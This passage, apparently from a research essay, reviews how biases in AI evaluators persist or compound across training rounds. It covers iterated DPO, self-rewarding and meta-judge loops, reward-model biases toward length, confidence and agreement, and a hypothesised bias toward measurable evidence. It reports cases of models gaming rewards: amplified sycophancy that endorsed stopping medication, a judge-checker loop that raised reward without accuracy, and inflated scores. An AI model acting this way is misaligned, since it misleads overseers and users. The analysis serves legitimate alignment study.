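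In a second experiment, models brainstormed twenty new acronyms each round from the previous round's examples. Language models tend to favour common words. Without a filter, the share of acronyms that were common words started between 10 and 50 per cent and ended above 90 per cent in four of five runs. A filter that passed on only uncommon acronyms kept the final share between 22 and 50 per cent. In Ren and colleagues' figures, the filtered share fell in only one of the five runs, from 40 to 34 per cent, and held steady or rose in the others. The filter therefore mostly slowed the drift, although they write that it pushed the share below its starting level.

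The third experiment comes closest to ordinary training. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote several answers to each prompt, and another language model ranked them for helpfulness. The Llama model then trained on the best and worst answers by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Its answers grew much longer than those of a model trained by reinforcement learning without this loop. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, though a stronger demand for brevity did reduce it. The ranking model was not trained, so this is accumulation rather than compounding. GPT-4 scored the helpfulness, and language models tend to prefer long answers, so part of the measured improvement in helpfulness may be due to length.

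None of these experiments tracked legible evidence. Ren and colleagues note that loops in which one model evaluates another's answers don't directly fit their assumptions, although the theory can offer some insight if the evaluations are treated as part of the data.

### If the shared prior already favours checkable evidence

The prior may favour measurable evidence. A learner could pick up the rule "prefer the proposal with more milestones" from a handful of verdicts, but it would need a great many to learn "prefer the proposal whose questions will matter in ten years", and perhaps no number would be enough. A prior that favours easily learned rules would favour the first. But this is a guess about evaluators, and the finding by Bharadwaj and colleagues that evaluators also reward vague answers counts against it. If the prior favours vagueness, a chain of evaluators would drift toward vagueness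 instead.

There is better evidence that some shared prior exists. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma base models and found systematic differences in the values they favoured. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of preference data. So preference training doesn't erase what an evaluator inherits from its base model, at least for values, and successors built on the same base will probably inherit it too.

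If that inheritance includes a preference for checkable evidence, starting with an unbiased evaluator gives no lasting protection, because the preference returns in each successor. This corresponds to a positive s in the first model. Comparing a successor's verdicts with its predecessor's wouldn't reveal the problem, because their shared prior makes them agree.

Using a different base model in each round may not help much. When Ren and colleagues mixed GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 in one chain, the bias still grew. The theory requires only that the models be biased in the same direction, and models trained on similar text may well be. If their biases point in different directions, the chain may end up expressing the stronger ones rather than an average. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, a study of language change, cites work in which this happened in chains of learners with different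 biases.

A benchmark can fail in the same way as the check on the screen puzzle. If the better proposal in each test pair usually also has more milestones, an evaluator that counts milestones and one that judges quality will both pass, and a developer who selects by score can't choose between them. To distinguish them, the benchmark needs pairs in which the better proposal is harder to check.

### What to measure in a real loop

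A bias that stays at 0.05 round after round is consistent with a = 0.8 and s = 0.01, but also with a = 1 and s = 0. In the first case, the bias would fade if developers removed whatever adds 0.01 each round. In the second, nothing is being added, and the bias would last indefinitely.

A researcher could estimate a by running two copies of the loop that differ only in the first evaluator, with ten extra points of bias planted in one of them. Each round multiplies the gap between the copies by a, while s affects both equally and cancels out. After ten rounds, the gap would be about one point if a is 0.8 and still ten points if a is 1. With 400 matched pairs per evaluator, the standard error on the gap is about 3.5 points, so the test could probably tell these two cases apart. After one round, the gaps would be eight and ten points, which are too close for the test to distinguish. Training runs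 also vary by chance, so the researcher would need to run each copy of the loop several times.

Measuring s requires an evaluator with no bias and one round of training, so that any bias found afterwards is new. Detecting a bias of one point would take about 10,000 pairs, enough to reduce the standard error to half a point. An easier way to get some evidence about the direction of s is to run a chain inside the prompt, with no training. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this method to find out what a model's prior favours. The method assumes that the model's answers are sampled at random from the plausible ones. If the model always gives the most probable answer, the chain will make the prior look stronger than it is.

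The researcher also needs to know whether training restarts and, if so, what is reset. The 23 per cent in the second model assumes that the original model writes the answers afresh every round. If only the weights are reset, a change can still pass from round to round through the training data. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned the same base model in each of ten rounds, but always on text that the previous round's model had written. They tracked how consistently sentences with similar meanings took similar forms. Their measure of this peaked at 0.47 in the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth, although every round began from identical weights. Passing on the 70 per cent of the text that a larger model scored highest on tasks such as question answering prevented the decline, but passing on a random 70 per cent didn't. A record of a real loop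 therefore has to show which model wrote each round's training data as well as which weights the training began from.

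## When training on a predecessor's output strengthens a trait

A successor can learn from its predecessor by imitation or by selection. In imitation, developers train the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs. In selection, they show it pairs of outputs and train it to write more like the preferred one and less like the rejected one. An evaluator that learns to match its predecessor's verdicts on pairs of proposals is imitating, even though those verdicts are preferences. An evaluator that writes several assessments of one proposal and then trains on a ranking of them is learning by selection. Imitation trains the successor toward the predecessor's level of a trait, though it can end up above or below that level. Selection sets no such level, so a trait can keep growing as long as the preferred outputs contain more of it than the rejected ones.

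In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) planted seven traits in language models: bliss (a mystical, gushing tone), superstitious optimism, sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment (here, reckless financial advice). An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. For each trait, they trained a first model on a small set of examples, then trained each later model on data its predecessor produced.

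Each model answered 12 questions per trait. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait, and scored their coherence separately. Roe and colleagues counted a run as growth if any round from the fourth onward scored at least 15 points above the seeded model. They chose 15 points to avoid mistaking scoring noise for growth. This threshold suits a search for dramatic changes, but it would not count a rise from 6 to 14 as growth, even though the loop had more than doubled the trait's score.

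### Imitation mostly preserved or weakened the traits

Two of the three training regimes used imitation. In the chat experiments, models with 4 billion and 70 billion parameters learned from their predecessors' advice on work, health and personal dilemmas. In the document experiments, models with 1 to 32 billion parameters learned from free-form texts their predecessors wrote from neutral opening lines. Each round normally restarted from the initial model, so a trait could reach the next round only through the text.

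Traits grew in 12 of the 270 document trials: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. Growth was also rare in the chat experiments, and tiny changes in the data could reverse it. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 new examples a round, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth round. Larger datasets gave steadier results. Bliss stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 examples a round, and in other runs it lasted 20 rounds without growing. This stability looks like an a of about 1 and an s of about zero in the formula b(t+1) = a·b(t) + s.

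Roe and colleagues reran some of the chat runs in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the original seeded model, 36 of them for hopelessness, but in only 1 of 170 that also retrained the seeded model. The second figure probably makes growth look more fragile than it is, because planting a trait was close to all-or-nothing and a retrained model often never acquired the trait in the first place. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples moved the seeded model from the 5 per cent threshold to the 40 per cent one.

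I think these results are compatible with the theory of iterated learning, although they seem to contradict it. The theory predicts that repeated training strengthens the biases the initial model already has. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, which applies the theory to fine-tuning, argues that passing on as many as 50,000 passages a round slows the growth of these biases but doesn't stop it. But Roe and colleagues mostly planted traits that the initial models didn't favour. Before planting, the two chat models scored about 2 and 4.5 for hopelessness, so the theory predicts that a planted excess of hopelessness would fade.

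A bias toward measurable evidence wouldn't fade in this way if base models already have it. The experiments on planted traits are therefore better evidence about an accidental skew in one evaluator than about a bias that the whole model family shares.

### Selection that continues from the last checkpoint

The third regime used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a 4-billion-parameter model. In each round, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and training continued from the latest weights. Superstitious optimism grew in most settings, bliss grew strongly, cynicism grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. Some runs reached the maximum score on the trait scale.

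Models from the early rounds scored about the same as the initial model, so the trait was at first too faint for the scoring to detect. A developer who tested only the first evaluator and found nothing could miss this kind of growth.

The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back. Roe and colleagues explain that the trait should grow whenever the model that supplies the preferred answers shows more of it than the model that supplies the rejected ones, even if the trait scores are too coarse to detect the difference.

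Growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its scores stopped rising after the second round. Some imitation experiments ran without restarts, which makes it possible to separate the effect of carrying over the weights from the effect of selection.

| | Restart from the initial model | Continue from the last checkpoint |
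|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Growth in 12 of 270 document trials and a few chat settings | None in a document test on one model; hopelessness still grew in some chat runs |
| Selection | Little or no growth, with one exception | Growth across a wide range of settings |

Carrying over the weights didn't produce reliable growth without selection, and neither did selection without carrying over the weights.

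It's less clear that restarting would protect a heavier training run. With unlimited data and training, DPO has a known solution:

new probability ∝ starting probability × (probability under the preferred source ÷ probability under the rejected source)^(1/β)

Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1, one of the values in the experiments, and the latest model differs from the initial one only in that its odds of showing the trait are 1.2 times as high. A complete round of training that restarts from the initial model would raise the odds to 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times their initial value. Continuing from the latest model would raise them to about 7.4 times that value, so in theory the trait compounds either way.

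The experiments differed from this ideal because the training was light. Each round normally made one pass through 40 to 160 pairs. A restarted model moved a short distance from the same starting point each time, while a continued model accumulated these moves. If this explanation is right, the protection came from combining restarts with light training. The exception with the larger dataset fits this account, although the formula does not explain why the growth stopped after two rounds.

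Restarting also does not reduce a bias in the initial model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports that reward models, a type of evaluator, favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", when built on Llama and words about relationships, such as "love", when built on Gemma. When the researchers trained both on identical preference data, the gap narrowed early and then levelled off about a third of the way through. Largely removing the difference between these two bases took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. An evaluator that restarts each round and trains on a few thousand verdicts will probably keep most of what its base model favours.

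### Would loss of coherence expose the bias?

When imitation strengthened a trait, it usually also damaged the model's writing. The most superstitiously optimistic chat model answered almost entirely in emojis. A 70-billion-parameter model with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies in a loop. Under continued DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high, but sentences were much shorter on average by the fourth round. Roe and colleagues regard this damage as a partial safeguard, since a model that has drifted far also becomes less useful.

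This argument fits sycophancy poorly. In the runs where sycophancy grew, the answers fell into stock phrases of praise and endorsed plans such as stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils, but they still read fluently. A reader who checked only whether the answers made sense could easily have approved them.

Measurability bias would probably be even harder to notice. If an evaluator only picks one of two proposals, its answers can't become incoherent, because either choice is a well-formed answer. If it also writes out its reasons, they may become clearer as the bias grows. "This proposal has forty dated milestones and the other has three" is short and clear, while an argument about which questions will matter in ten years is likely to be longer and full of qualifications. A model that graded the reasons for clarity might reward the growing bias.

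*Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found a related gap between apparent and real improvement when language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, revised their own text using their own feedback, without any training. In a text-generation task with up to ten rounds, the models' estimates of their improvement rose much faster than the true improvement, so their bias toward their own output grew. The revisions increasingly satisfied mistaken feedback, which is closer to accumulation than to compounding. A developer who tracked only the models' own scores would still have seen steady progress.

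### How far the result carries over to evaluators

Roe and colleagues trained models that write answers, and no evaluator chose between those answers during training. In the preference experiments, they assumed that the newest model's output always wins. They defend this as a stylised case in which users come to like whatever the latest model does. This assumption is close to the most favourable one for growth of the trait, because the newest output wins however strongly it shows the trait. A real evaluator compares particular outputs and can reject those that show too much of it.

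Ordinary reward-model training on a predecessor's verdicts looks more like the imitation experiments. Those experiments suggest that an accidental skew will usually persist or fade if developers restart from the base model each round. But a verdict carries much less information than a page of advice, and nobody has shown that the same pattern holds for training on verdicts.

Evaluators may pick up some skews more readily than others. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge model saw worked examples in its prompt before deciding whether to accept answers. Examples skewed toward acceptance raised its acceptance rate to 20–30 points above the human consensus, while an equal skew toward rejection left the rate close to that consensus. If training has a similar effect, a successor might copy an excess of verdicts in favor of milestones but not an equal excess against them. However,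 the experiment tested only leniency, and it put the examples in the judge's prompt rather than using them to change its weights.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) examined a preference closer to a bias toward legible evidence. LLM judges preferred answers with diverse citations more strongly than human judges did, although the LLMs couldn't look up the cited content. The paper compared the two groups at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the preference would grow over further rounds. It does suggest that replacing human labels with model verdicts could add some bias at the start.

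### When a trait comes with quality

Selection can strengthen a trait that nobody prefers for its own sake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when this happens. For weak selection and a trait that an answer either has or lacks, it comes to:

change in the trait's share ≈ strength of selection × p(1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the share of answers that already have the trait, and the reward gap is the average reward of answers with the trait minus the average reward of those without it. The reason for the gap doesn't affect the calculation. If p is 20 per cent, the selection strength is 1 and the gap is 0.2, the share rises by about three percentage points, as in one round of the earlier example. If p is 1 per cent instead, the share rises by only 0.2 points, because there are few such answers to select.

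Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions in which the user suggests a false answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a model write several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. With the same reward model, choosing from more answers made agreement more common on questions where the agreeing answers had scored higher on average, and less common where the correcting answers had.

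According to their theory, a trial run with weak selection may also fail to predict what strong selection will do. Strong selection depends heavily on the best-scoring answers. If a few answers with the trait score extremely well, strong selection can spread the trait even when answers with it score worse on average.

Even when the first evaluator has no bias toward measurable evidence, the proposals it picks can contain more of that evidence than the ones it rejects. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and 60 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the poor ones list detailed milestones. An ideal evaluator always picks the better of two proposals and chooses at random when they are equally good. Milestones then appear in 55 per cent of the winners and 45 per cent of the losers. When one proposal is better and only one of the two lists milestones, the one with milestones wins 69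 per cent of the time.

A successor that trains on these verdicts can get a fair share of them right just by looking for milestones. If it finds quality harder to recognise, it will rely partly on that shortcut and prefer milestones on matched pairs, although its predecessor didn't. In the first model above, this would appear as a positive s, even if the shared prior contains no preference for legible evidence.

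More verdicts of the same kind won't remove the shortcut, because milestones do predict the winner in them. Penalising milestones would weaken it but throw away useful information. An evaluator that couldn't recognise quality would be right on 69 per cent of the pairs if it followed milestones, but would do no better than chance if it had to ignore them. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) likewise reports that preference training can strengthen an undesired trait that accompanies quality, and that existing remedies don't fully solve the problem without making the answers worse.

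Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower penalty that applies only to questions where the user is wrong. It subtracts just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from rising above its original level. In theory this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they haven't tested how well it works in practice. It also requires a way to recognise the questions where agreement is a fault. A program can count milestones, but a similar penalty for them would require deciding which proposals have more milestones than their merits justify, and that is the judgement the funder wanted help with.

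Another remedy is to train on pairs in which the trait does not indicate quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* adds misleading cues to comparisons whose correct verdict is known, then rewards a judge for reaching that verdict despite the cues. This is also selection, but it works against the bias. For proposals, the method would need pairs in which the better project is harder to check. A funder could build some by deleting the milestones from a strong application, but no one can yet label pairs whose correct verdict depends on what will matter in ten years.

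### Biases that survive attempts to remove them

Removing a bias from the evaluator can protect the models that train on its verdicts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models before and after DPO. The example answers became longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks after training on an ordinary reward model's verdicts. With a corrected reward model, the number of paragraphs rose only from five to six in the Gemma example and didn't change in the Llama one. These are illustrative examples, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size.

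Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for remaining biases. Four of the models were recent and close to the best available. One test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. The older model favoured padding, while several of the newer ones were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. Training an evaluator not to favour milestones could have a similar result, with the evaluator picking the checkable proposal less than half the time.

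The models were also biased against expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. Even when an answer was wrong, all five models favoured the version without the hedge. Of the two proposals in the example, an honest case for long-term importance contains a lot of hedging and a list of milestones needs very little, so an evaluator could favour the milestones just because they sound confident.

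Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases without retraining. For hedging, they averaged a reward model's internal activations on hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct answers. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space that roughly represents hedging. They removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. The penalty for hedging shrank, and average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1 per cent. The same method reduced the length bias, with accuracy at 69.3 per cent.

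Fein and colleagues tested agreement with the user by adding a user's suggestion to questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. Fein and colleagues also consider sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models hard to fix this way. The correlations between style and reward averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

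Measurability bias could combine both kinds of trait. A preference for figures over prose might be as easy to remove as the preference for length. The habit of trusting milestones looks more like agreement with the user, since milestones are often a good guide and users are often right. Fein and colleagues worked mostly on tasks with verifiable answers and tested neither part. A researcher could do so by building a direction from pairs of proposals that present the same facts as figures or as prose, then removing it from an evaluator. Testing the evaluator on matched pairs would show whether the bias had fallen, and testing it on pairs in which the milestones do identify the better project would show what it had lost.

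## Models that reward themselves

Self-rewarding loops include an evaluator, which Roe and colleagues left out of their preference experiments. The same model writes and judges the outputs, so any change in which outputs get high scores affects the next round's training data.

### One model as writer and judge

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a loop of this kind on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers to follow instructions, and on 1,630 worked evaluations to score answers out of five. A language model wrote the evaluations, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those that ranked the answers as human raters had.

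Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored every answer three times, and the average became the answer's reward.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a preferred and a rejected answer, unless their scores were equal.
5. The model trained on these pairs by DPO, starting from its latest weights.

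The scoring instructions gave one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Splitting quality into these parts made the model a more accurate judge. Before training on any worked evaluations, it ranked pairs of answers as people did 65.1 per cent of the time with these instructions, but only 26.6 per cent of the time with instructions that described five grades of overall quality. The list may also favour long answers, which have more room to cover the question.

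Yuan and colleagues ran the loop for two self-rewarded rounds and measured the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate rose from 9.9 per cent to 15.4 and then 20.4. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models. The model's agreement with human rankings of pairs rose too, from 78.7 per cent to 80.4 and then 81.7, although the loop added no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also follows scoring instructions better. The judging test set had only 541 examples, so each agreement figure has a standard error of nearly two points and the gain in judging is uncertain.

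Average answer length grew by 42 per cent in the first self-rewarded round and 64 per cent in the second. The faster growth is consistent with compounding, but heavier training could also explain it, because the second round used 6,942 pairs and the first used 3,964.

Better agreement with people doesn't rule out a growing bias toward length, since the human raters may have preferred long answers too. The training loop also wasn't fully closed, because Yuan and colleagues used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each training run.

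### Answers that keep getting longer

Answers can lengthen even more when the judge never changes. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds. They used a fixed external reward model to choose between its answers in the second and third rounds. Without a length penalty, the average answer on AlpacaEval grew from about 1,400 characters to about 5,600, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. This growth was the accumulated effect of a reward model bias that stayed the same throughout.

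The longer answers won 57.6 per cent of comparisons, but the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long, was 45.5 per cent. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder questions, three rounds without a length penalty gave a win rate of 18.1 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for ordinary DPO without repeated rounds. With a length penalty from the second round onward, answers stayed near 2,000 characters and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval reached 50.5 per cent.

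One of the verbose answers in the paper is about why the moon is visible during the day. It lists numbered reasons under bold headings, and the first reason includes the claim that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun. The sun is about 400,000 times brighter. Some of the added material that looks like legible evidence in this answer is therefore false.

These results show that a trait a judge favours can grow severalfold in three rounds while the headline win rate rises. They don't show that legible evidence grows similarly, because Liu, Zhou and colleagues report meaningless repetition in the overlong answers. A researcher could separate legible evidence from padding by counting figures, citations and list items per thousand characters in each round.

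Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured the length preference in the judge's choices. Every model trained by DPO contains an implicit score for each answer:

reward = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the model it started from)

Chen and colleagues scored a model's own answers by how much more likely training had made them, then used the scores to pick the best and worst. In the first round, the answers picked as best were on average 1,031 characters longer than those picked as worst. The researchers suspect that this bias towards length comes from human raters who favoured wordier answers in the original preference data.

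They then subtracted a small amount of reward for every character, adjusting the amount until preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length. The difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The same adjustment would be risky for milestones. If good proposals contain more milestones, removing the difference between winners and losers would make an unbiased evaluator biased against milestones.

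Chen and colleagues write that iteration compounds the length bias, because each round reinforces long answers and the model then writes longer ones. This can happen without any change in the judge, so by itself it is accumulation.

### When the loop trains the judge too

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds direct training in judging. The loop starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which writes seven answers to each prompt and scores each answer eleven times, justifying every score in writing. The model then acts as a "meta-judge" by comparing pairs of its own judgements of the answer whose scores vary most, with each pair shown in both orders. Elo ratings, also used in chess, turn these comparisons into a ranking of the judgements. The model trains on the best and worst answers and on the best and worst judgements.

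The paper also controls answer length. It treats answers that score within a set distance of the top as equally good and uses the shortest of them as the preferred answer. For the rejected answer, it uses the longest of those that score near the bottom.

Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent, while answers stayed at around 2,000 characters. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5 per cent, so training the judge helped by these measures.

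The meta-judge became much more biased toward high scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent of the time after one round of training, because the loop had rewarded judgements that gave high scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 out of 5 to more than 4.7 in two rounds, which left less room to distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. The bias compounded because the evaluator's growing preference affected the next round's training data.

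A second bias, based on position, appeared at the same time. When two judgements gave the same score, the meta-judge picked the one shown first 48 per cent of the time in the first round and 88 per cent in the second. This looks like a large s in the formula b(t+1) = a·b(t) + s. The meta-judge started with a slight preference for the judgement shown second, so growth of that bias can't explain the change. The loop didn't train the meta-judge directly, but the meta-judge shared its weights with the writer and the judge and changed as a side effect of training them. Showing each pair in both orders helped balance the training data but didn't stop the position bias from growing.

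The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and report that position bias hindered further improvement in the third. The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.2 per cent before the loop, 66.6 per cent after two rounds and 63.0 per cent after four. The win rate rose in every round, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed that the biases had grown and that the judge had lost its earlier gain.

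Training the judge may also have increased its preference for length, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the length control was switched off in the fourth round, answers grew by 148 characters in the loop that had trained its judge and by 96 in the loop that hadn't. These were single runs, and the saved models were picked by hand.

### When the reward is the model's own probability

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to explain mathematically why such loops improve instead of collapsing. They simplify the judge by setting an answer's reward to the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the model instead writes out a score, which can differ from this log-probability. Fu and colleagues defend their choice by citing experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

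Their main theorem concerns how concentrated the final model's probabilities become. It limits the share of prompts on which the model's most likely answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to:

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

In this bound, n is the number of training examples per round and T is the number of rounds. The starting model's weakness is κ₀, the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If p is always 1 per cent, κ₀ is 100. The lowest probability that the most likely answer has on any prompt in any round is c, and γ measures that answer's smallest lead over the second most likely answer.

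The influence of a poor start fades in the sense that the term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With κ₀ = 100, c = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the part in square brackets is 20 after one round, 13 after two, 10.9 after three and 10.3 after four.

The fading can at most halve the quantity in brackets. The definition of c includes the starting model, so κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the term that fades is never larger than the term that stays. A weak starting model can still affect the remaining term through c.

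The theorem's definition of success is a larger problem for an evaluator's bias. Fu and colleagues define the "optimal" answer as the model's own most likely answer, so a model that puts 99 per cent of its probability on a fabricated citation for every prompt meets the standard. Convergence therefore means that the model concentrates its probability on one answer, which may be wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to fit an external preference, but they describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. It guards against a model spreading its probability too thinly, but not against a bias that already makes the wrong answer the most likely one.

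Under the earlier update rule, which weights each answer's probability by exp(η × reward), each round squares the odds if the reward is the logarithm of the old probability and η is 1. If a prompt has two possible answers and the model starts by giving the legible one 60 per cent, the odds in its favour rise from 1.5 to 2.25, then to about 5.1 and 25.6. Its share rises to about 69, 84 and 96 per cent. A smaller η would slow this down, but the legible answer would still come to dominate.

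Chen and colleagues' implicit score gives a different result because it rewards an answer for how much its probability rose in the last round of training, not for the probability itself. If training found the exact optimum each time, the legible answer's odds would grow by the same factor in every round. The table compares the two rewards. For the implicit score, it assumes that an initial round of DPO had raised the legible answer's probability from 50 to 60 per cent.

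| Round | Reward is the answer's log-probability | Reward is the latest rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% |

In the first self-rewarding loop, the judge's preference doubles each round on the log-odds scale, so *a* is 2. In the second, the preference stays constant, so *a* is 1 and only the outputs drift.

Under the first rule, a slight preference would grow quickly in an evaluator that rewarded its own most likely verdicts. If the evaluator picked the milestones on 56 per cent of its attempts at a matched pair, it would pick them about 62 per cent of the time after one round, 72 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three.

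The same process can also improve a model. If the correct answer starts at 60 per cent and a wrong answer at 40, the correct one reaches 96 per cent after three rounds. If the starting shares are reversed, it falls to 4 per cent. Accuracy therefore rises when the model's most common answer is right on most questions. This would explain how a loop with no new information can raise a benchmark score while also making the model repeat its usual errors more often.

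The example treats each kind of answer as a single text, but real models can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose the legible 60 per cent is spread evenly over six wordings and the other 40 per cent evenly over two. Each legible wording then has a probability of 10 per cent, and each of the others 20 per cent. After one round, the legible share falls to about 43 per cent, because the rule rewards individual texts, not kinds of text. Lists of milestones may well be more formulaic than arguments about long-term importance, which would give them an advantage under this rule, but none of these studies tested that.

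### A judge that checks its own judging

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to self-agreement on judge models. The researchers trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to decide whether answers followed written rules. In one variant, the model earned reward when its verdicts agreed with the majority of its own attempts. Its accuracy on a set of difficult rules rose from 60.8 to 65.3 per cent, then fell to 56.5.

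The main method has two stages. First, the judge reads an answer and a list of rules, explains its reasoning and gives a YES or NO verdict on each rule. Then a copy of the same model, called the checker, reads the judge's work and grades it. The judge makes eight attempts at each task and learns from those the checker grades above that task's average. After every training step, the checker receives the judge's new weights. The reward uses no human labels or stronger model.

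In the first design, the checker also answered YES or NO for each rule, and the reward was the share of YES answers. The judge and the checker shared their weights and answer format, so anything that made the judge answer YES more often did the same to the checker. Training could therefore raise the reward without making the judge more accurate. Between steps 10 and 100, the average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, while accuracy went from 72.9 to 73.0 per cent and the share of YES verdicts rose from 73 to 79 per cent.

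In the second design, the checker gave a single grade from 0 to 4 for the judge's reasoning as a whole. The reward rose by slightly less, from 0.484 to 0.656, but accuracy rose from 72.4 to 78.7 per cent and the share of YES verdicts hardly changed. Changing the form of the checker's answer was enough to make a rising reward reflect real progress, which it had not done in the first design.

The improvement still didn't last indefinitely. To decide when to stop, Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with labels that people had verified. They calculated:

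V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error as a share of the grading scale. The checker's error counts double because training depends on differences between grades. If two grades are each off by half a point in opposite directions, their difference is off by a full point. For the 9-billion-parameter model, V peaked at about step 130 of 200.

After that point, the results diverged:

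| Qwen3.5-9B | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult rules, accuracy | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full list of rules, accuracy | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers, accuracy | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

The difficult rules were mostly about format and explicit instructions. One required every sentence of an answer to begin with "highway". The judge therefore kept improving on rules that are easy to state and check, but got worse on medical advice and the quality of summaries. A growing measurability bias would produce a similar pattern.

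It is also a small example of the danger Christiano described, in which people choose the repaired system by an easily measured score. The version at step 130 beat the untrained model on all four outside benchmarks, but a developer who picked the version with the highest accuracy on the difficult rules would have chosen step 180, which beat the untrained model on only two.

However, the experiment measured how accurately the judge applied each rule, not how much weight it gave to legible evidence. The rules came from a fixed list, so the judge never had to weigh a checkable merit against an uncheckable one. The accuracy figures for the full list are also less certain because a panel of language models supplied the labels. The late decline was much smaller in a 27-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on the full list fell from 96.0 to 95.3 per cent by the end of a shorter run.

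A frozen checker did worse than one that changed with the judge. With the untrained model as the frozen checker, accuracy on the difficult rules peaked at 62.7 per cent, and accuracy on medical answers eventually fell to 76.0 per cent. So freezing an evaluator rules out compounding but doesn't guarantee a better successor.

### Does removing one bias strengthen another?

These loops typically penalise a known bias, such as length. Training still rewards high scores, so it might then favour another trait that the judge overvalues. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* fits this pattern, since its length control held answers at about 2,000 characters while the biases toward high scores and first position grew. But the paper doesn't report those two biases for a run without length control, so they might have grown anyway.

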